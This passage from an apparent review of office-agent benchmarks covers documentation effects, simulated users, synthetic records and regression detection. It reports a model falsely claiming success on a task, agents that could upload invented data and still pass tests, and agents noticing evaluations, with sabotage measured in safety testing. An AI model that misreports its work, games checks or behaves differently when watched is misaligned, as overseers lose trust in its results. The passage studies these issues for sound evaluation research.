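| Gain from documentation | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 9.8 to 30.8 | −0.9 to 7.8 |

With documentation, scores on the hub tasks reached about 73, the same level as scores on the other tasks without it. The models probably already knew the older operations and had to read about the new ones. Familiarity with an interface therefore seems to account for part of an agent's score.

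The other tasks also had less room to improve, but that can't explain the whole difference. With documentation, agents recovered about 41% of the points they had missed on hub tasks, but only 13% on the others. A more serious concern is that 13 tasks is a very small sample, and they may differ from the other 35 in another way, such as how easily an agent can guess an operation's name.

The effect also varied between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and Devstral each gained more than 31 points on hub tasks and lost slightly on the rest, as the explanation predicts. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern, gaining 0.4 points on hub tasks and 7.4 on the others.

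Familiarity with an application is a good reason to score well, because an agent that already knows Google Calendar is more useful to an office that uses it. The score therefore supports a claim about well-known software, but not the same claim about a calendar that a company built for itself.

Unfamiliarity can also make an agent look worse than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely reported success on a hub task in Box when it had no documentation, but completed the same task when the documentation was in its prompt. The first result is evidence of how well the model can work out an undocumented interface by trial and error, which few employers would ask an assistant to do.

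Pysklo and colleagues suggest including recently introduced or invented operations, so that agents have to learn from what they read during the run. In the design review task, the task designer could rename the calendar's operations, document the new names, and compare scores before and after. Bean and colleagues recommend testing incidental skills separately. An agent that fails the design review task could get a second task that supplies the event's identifier and new time. If it fails that too, it probably can't use the calendar tool, and the first failure is weak evidence about its ability to find a free hour.

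### Which work the tasks represent

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with a US government database of occupations. They used a language model to match a sample of the benchmarks' tasks to kinds of work and skills, and people who checked 90 of the matches mostly agreed with them. Most tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounted for 1.4% of the tasks, and legal work for 0.3%.

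The two skills the benchmarks tested most were getting information and working with computers. Together they account for less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. The benchmarks largely left out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to researchers favouring work that is easy to describe and check. Designers of office benchmarks face the same pressure when they accept only tasks with one correct outcome. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's results on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Similarly, results from a benchmark of meetings that always have one earliest free hour can't predict how an agent would handle a week with no free hours.

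A benchmark can support a claim about rescheduling with a fair sample of rescheduling requests, without covering the whole labour market. But only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling.

An office could collect every request its assistants receive in a month, draw 100 at random, and try to turn each into a task. If only 40 have a result that an evaluator can check, the author should report that number with the score. An agent that passes 80% of the 40 has succeeded on 32 of the 100 requests, and the score doesn't show how it would do on the other 60.

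Hua and colleagues propose a short record that makes such limits visible. For the design review, it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Rescheduling a meeting and updating the related records |
| Tested setting | Four tools, a small seeded workplace and a written policy; nobody answers questions |
| Required work product | The moved event, an email to Priya Shah, an updated card and a copy of the agenda |
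| Evaluated result | The final records, the time given in the email, and the ban on moving other people's meetings |

The last two fields often differ. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13, an agent could change established content from the source data and still pass. In one task, the agent must upload a table of users to a storage service. It could upload invented rows and still pass all six tests, because they check only that the script works and that a non-empty file appears in the expected location.

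The task asks for that table, so the lack of a comparison with the original is a fault. Hua and colleagues treat a missing check differently if neither the task nor the benchmark's claim mentions the requirement. For example, the design review's contract doesn't check whether the new hour suits the project's schedule. The score is still valid for what the user requested, but it can't support a claim that the agent manages projects well.

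### Tools, prompts and surrounding software

Even a representative task can give a misleading score if the agent will work under different conditions. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark's tools, simulated users, permissions and policies may not match those of a particular product. Anyone who applies the result to that product has to show that it transfers.

The documentation experiment gives some idea of how much a prompt can matter. For tasks that used only Linear, Pysklo and colleagues compared prompts with no documentation, with only Linear's documentation, and with documentation for all four services. The last version was about 22,300 tokens long.

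| Model | Change in score with Linear's documentation | Change with all four |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.9 | −9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +2.1 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.3 | −10.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +12.8 | +9.2 |

The irrelevant pages seem to have distracted some models, while Grok did better with either version than with none. A ranking from a benchmark with four tools may not hold for an office agent whose prompt may describe dozens of tools, most of them useless for the task.

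Banerjee and colleagues present CRM-Agent-Bench's results as scores for whole systems. Their reference agent sends each part of a conversation to a component with its own instructions and tools. The same model could behave differently in another arrangement, so a score may not predict how well it will work for someone who buys access to the model alone.

### Cooperative users

Simulated users are another unrealistic condition. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of the τ-bench tasks when people played the customer. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%. The simulated users were also more polite and wordier than the people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

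An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing only that model raised the same agent's retail score from 67.0% to 75.9%.

A single score also hides how an agent's success varies among the people it serves. When Americans played the customer in 18 of the retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the last figure comes from only 22 people. A simulated user that speaks in only one style could not have revealed this gap.

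Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. Sim2Real rewrote one model's instructions to reflect its findings about people. Some of the model's habits became more like theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Sim2Real suggests using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This seems sensible because it keeps most of the testing cheap.

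### Tidy and artificial records

Seeded workplaces are usually small and orderly. *SynAE* (2026) reports that developers who test agents on synthetic data seldom check its quality against real data, so the effect of this tidiness is hard to estimate.

*Agent-R²* (2026) offers indirect evidence from training. It used 1,000 matched pairs of tasks, one with real files and the other with files written by a model. The expert runs used 2.54 times as many tool calls with the real files. This suggests that real files take more work to search and understand, but the researchers also rewrote each task to suit its files, so the tasks themselves may have differed. Models trained on the two sets scored similarly on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, with 43.3% for real files and 41.4% for generated ones.

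A task author can measure the effect of clutter by adding several thousand unrelated emails and old meetings to the design review task's seed. The right answer is still 11:00, so a lower pass rate would show that the irrelevant data makes the agent less reliable.

Another reason artificial records might matter is that an agent may recognise the test and behave differently. Agents do notice such signs. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat. The agents' reports mentioned placeholder names, equipment readings of zero, and a clock that showed the same time twice. After the researchers fixed these details, the agents stopped describing the habitat as a simulation. In *Trilemma* (2026), one agent in a simulated workplace wondered, "Are Alice and Carol actual AI agents too?"

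Models can also tell tests from real use when researchers ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier study in which nine leading models judged 1,000 transcripts. The best score on agent transcripts was 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

Some benchmark authors already try to keep agents from suspecting a simulation. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), a test of criminal investigation from records, tells the agent that a data warehouse has already matched identifiers and times. The researchers hope this explanation will stop the agent from taking clean records as a sign of simulation.

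There is much less evidence that recognition changes what agents do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detecting a test and behaving differently were only weakly linked, although it studied the change in behaviour closely in only one model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they examined. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of it, and the study used chat prompts, not office tools.

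*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that, in safety testing, one group reduced measured sabotage by Google's Gemini agents to almost zero by making the environments more realistic and removing some nudges to misbehave. Because the group changed both, the drop may have had little to do with realism.

It is also unclear which features lead agents to recognise a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* attributes recognition more to whether the task is plausible than to how realistic the scenario looks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute separates these causes by running tasks from real use inside its test environment, so if a model suspects a test, the environment is the likely cause.

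None of these studies measured how often agents completed the task when only the appearance of office records changed, so the claim that artificial-looking records distort office benchmarks is plausible but unproven. Recognising a test can't help an agent find the first free hour, so the risk is probably greater for checks on restraint, such as whether the agent leaves other people's meetings alone. An author could test this by running the design review task twice with the same times and permissions, once with the existing names and once with "User A" and "Test Meeting 1".

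### Whether a score reveals a broken agent

If a score tracks ability, damaging an agent should lower it. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, tested this on τ²-bench's airline domain, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The experiment, run in August 2026, made seven separate changes:

- deleting the policy's rule on cancellations within 24 hours;
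- reversing another rule;
- removing the tool that cancels reservations;
- renaming an argument of a tool;
- telling the agent to transfer every customer to a person;
- keeping only the first 40% of the policy;
- keeping only the last four turns of the conversation.

Yadav ran every version on the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks and on 90 tasks that another model generated from the policy and tool descriptions, three for each of 30 requirements. Before the experiment, Yadav decided to count a change as detected if a suite's pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% interval for the fall excluded zero. The hand-written suite detected none of the seven changes, and the generated suite detected one.

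Simple arithmetic explains much of this. A change can lower the score only through tasks that it affects and that the agent used to pass. If there are $b$ such tasks in a suite of $N$, the largest fall it can cause is

$$\frac{b}{N}$$

Seven of the hand-written airline tasks involved cancelling a reservation, and the original agent passed three of them. Removing the cancellation tool could therefore lower the score by at most six points (3 of 50 tasks), which is below the ten-point threshold. Of the five changes whose affected tasks Yadav could identify in advance, four could change the score by at most ten points in either suite.

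| Change | Tasks | Largest expected fall | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation tool removed | Hand-written | 6 points | 4-point rise |
| Cancellation tool removed | Generated | 9 points | 8-point fall |
| Every customer transferred | Generated | 10 points | 14-point fall (detected) |
| Only 40% of the policy kept | Generated | 49 points | 2-point fall |

In the first row, the agent could no longer cancel a booking, so it failed all three cancellation tasks. But it happened to pass more of the unrelated tasks than before, so its total rose from 25 to 27. A developer who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent had slightly improved.

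The transfers lowered the score by more than the expected maximum because they also affected tasks that never mentioned a transfer. Checks on the final records barely detected this change, because an agent that hands over every customer can pass some tasks just as a null agent can. Scores from a model that read the conversations fell by 22 points.

Deleting most of the policy barely changed scores on the generated suite, even though 51 of its 90 tasks involved the deleted text. A suite can therefore fail to detect a change even when many of its tasks are relevant to it.

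Yadav recommends separate scores for each requirement or tool. On the seven hand-written cancellation tasks, removing the tool lowered the pass rate by 43 points, a drop that the same test did detect. Scores for small groups of tasks are noisy, however. In three further runs of each task, the original agent passed 3 of 21 attempts and the one without the tool passed none, so the gap shrank to 14 points.

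The experiment is a pilot. Yadav tried each change in one form, ran each task once per version, and used the same model as agent, simulated user and judge. Yadav also thought of the separate scores only after the main results. But the limit of $b/N$ is arithmetic, so it applies to any benchmark. If five of 100 office tasks involve the task board and an agent normally passes four of them, a complete failure of the board tool can lower the score by at most four points.

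### The case for synthetic benchmarks

If an office responded to these problems by testing agents on its own live work, it would lose much of what makes the results interpretable. Two agents would never get the same inbox, and nobody would know beforehand what the final records should be. *Fara-1.5* (2026) notes that researchers who control an environment's interface, database and seed can give every task a success criterion that a program can check.

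Mistakes are also harmless in a simulated workplace. Agents in these studies have deleted files, paid the wrong people and sent messages to invented addresses. An evaluator can count such mistakes only by letting them happen, which would be hard to justify with real customers. Because the records are synthetic, outside researchers can inspect a run without reading real people's email.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) says that digital tests are easy to repeat and can include hidden events at chosen moments, while tests in real conditions have natural timing, preferences, workarounds and consequences. It concludes that neither is better in every respect.

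Skills that models learn in synthetic environments can carry over to other tests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that training a model only on synthetic agent tasks substantially improved its performance on other benchmarks, while training only on code and search did not. This is some evidence that synthetic tasks exercise general abilities, but it does not show that the model would perform better in an office.

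A synthetic benchmark is best used to compare agents. If tidy records raise every agent's score by ten points, the difference between any two agents stays the same. But the difference changes when a condition helps some agents and hurts others, as the documentation did on the Linear tasks. A buyer should therefore repeat the comparison with the tools and prompts the office will use.

A larger claim needs evidence that the score predicts performance in deployment, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive criterion validity. An office could collect some of this evidence by giving several agents the same 50 real requests and having a person approve each change before it takes effect. If the agents that did best on the benchmark also need the fewest corrections, the office has more reason to rely on the benchmark when it scores another agent.

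### Claims that a score does and does not license

The claims in the middle column assume that the evaluator is accurate and that there are enough tasks and runs to rule out chance.

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| An agent passes 80% of a benchmark's office tasks | This model, with this harness and these tools, completes about 80% of tasks like these | The agent can do 80% of an office assistant's job |
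| Agent A beats agent B by ten points in the same harness | A is better at these tasks under these conditions | A will be better with a company's own calendar |
| An agent scores 54 on hub tasks without documentation | It often fails when it has to discover the new operations for itself | It can't use hubs |
| An agent passes 77.8% of tasks with a simulated customer | It works well with that simulated customer | It will solve 77.8% of real customers' problems |
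| The score stays the same after an update | The overall pass rate on these tasks has not changed much | Every tool still works |
| An agent passes the design review in 20 of 20 runs | It usually completes this request in this seeded workplace | It can be trusted to reschedule any meeting |
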